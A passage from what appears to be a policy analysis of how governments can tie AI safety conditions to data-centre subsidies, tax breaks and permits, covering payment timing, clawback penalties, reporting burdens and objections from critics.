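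States can also change the terms after a company has built a data centre. Donnellan reports that Washington state ended its exemption for replacement servers at existing data centres from July 2026. Because owners regularly replace their chips, much of an exemption's value comes long after construction. A company that accepts permanent safety obligations in return for a long exemption will want its contract to end those obligations if the state ends the exemption.

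### When to pay

Suppose a government offers $100 million for work that costs a company $70 million at the start. The government can pay immediately, in three equal yearly instalments as the company reaches milestones, or all at once after a final audit in three years. The invented example below compares a cloud company that can raise money at 6 percent with a small lab that pays 15 percent.

| Payment | Worth to the cloud company, $m | Worth to the lab, $m | Paid before the final audit, $m |
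|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| On milestones | 89 | 76 | 67 |
| After the audit | 84 | 66 | 0 |

The lab refuses to wait for payment until the final audit because that payment is worth $66 million today, less than the cost of the work. Paying only for results therefore protects taxpayers but excludes companies that are short of cash, where support is most likely to make a difference. Paying at milestones is a reasonable compromise. IFP suggests this for federal energy loans, with money for early design work before the whole project has passed its environmental review.

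Paying a subsidy later doesn't make up for a weak audit. Suppose a company is due a $100 million subsidy, compliance costs $60 million, and auditors catch 40 percent of breaches. A company that cheats saves $60 million and loses an expected $40 million, whether the government claws the subsidy back or refuses to pay it. To deter cheating, the total penalty, including the lost subsidy, has to be at least $150 million. The CHIPS Act's rule on research partnerships limits repayment to the amount of the award, which would be too little here. AI Now's interest charges and exclusion from future support could raise the penalty enough. Late payment helps if the company goes bankrupt, because the government doesn't have to recover money it never paid.

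In return for faster permits, the government could ask the company for a deposit that it loses if it breaks its promises. The government could also close the data centre, and AI Now proposes revoking permits for failures to disclose. But Carnegie's example site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a week's closure would cost around $45 million. A regulator is unlikely to order that over a late report, especially if hospitals or banks depend on the site. Smaller automatic penalties would be more believable for ordinary breaches.

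### Objections and replies

Conditions create paperwork. AI Now asks for monthly reports on water, energy and emissions and a yearly breakdown of jobs. This reporting is a minor expense for a $10 billion site but could use up most of a university's $200,000 compute voucher. A government can keep the burden in proportion by exempting small awards and accepting one audit for several programmes. It also needs to publish what it pays, because otherwise nobody can judge whether a condition was worth the money. At least 14 states failed to disclose how much revenue they lost to data-centre tax breaks, according to the research group Good Jobs First (cited in Fortune, 2026).

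Conditions can also favour large companies, because much of the cost of strong security doesn't depend on size. A $500 million security programme would take nearly all of the $543 million that a 100-megawatt site gains from opening early, but less than 2 percent of a 5-gigawatt cluster's $27 billion. IFP's minimum of 5 gigawatts would prevent most developers from building their own zone. Smaller developers could rent space in one if the government required the owner to admit them on fair terms. Without such a rule, the zones would help the leaders, which the race models predict would have mixed effects on safety.

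Many critics think the industry is too profitable to deserve public help. Wyden's staff call the existing incentives unnecessary, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that subsidising data centres' electricity would probably waste money. Offering faster reviews and priority access instead costs the treasury less but has other drawbacks. Shorter reviews can miss environmental damage, and moving a data centre to the front of the grid queue may delay somebody else's factory or housing. Giving one data centre priority for a gas turbine makes another buyer wait. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a budget.

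The opposite objection is that some of this support isn't a subsidy. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* makes this argument about the immediate write-off, and the National Taxpayers Union makes it about sales tax exemptions for data-centre equipment. On this view, a safety condition turns ordinary tax treatment into a privilege that officials can withhold. That is a good reason to attach safety conditions to grants, land and permits before attaching them to general tax rules. The objection matters less for a special credit, such as the 35 percent credit that OpenAI requested for AI data centres. Nobody has received that credit yet, and it would be large enough to support serious obligations.

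A government can also require the work directly. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum fine comes to about $36 million a year, close to the $40 million a year in state incentives for Carnegie's example site. Losing support can therefore hurt a company as much as a fine, but the company can avoid that risk by never accepting the support. A legal duty is more reliable for work that every frontier developer needs to do, while conditional funding is better suited to work beyond that minimum.
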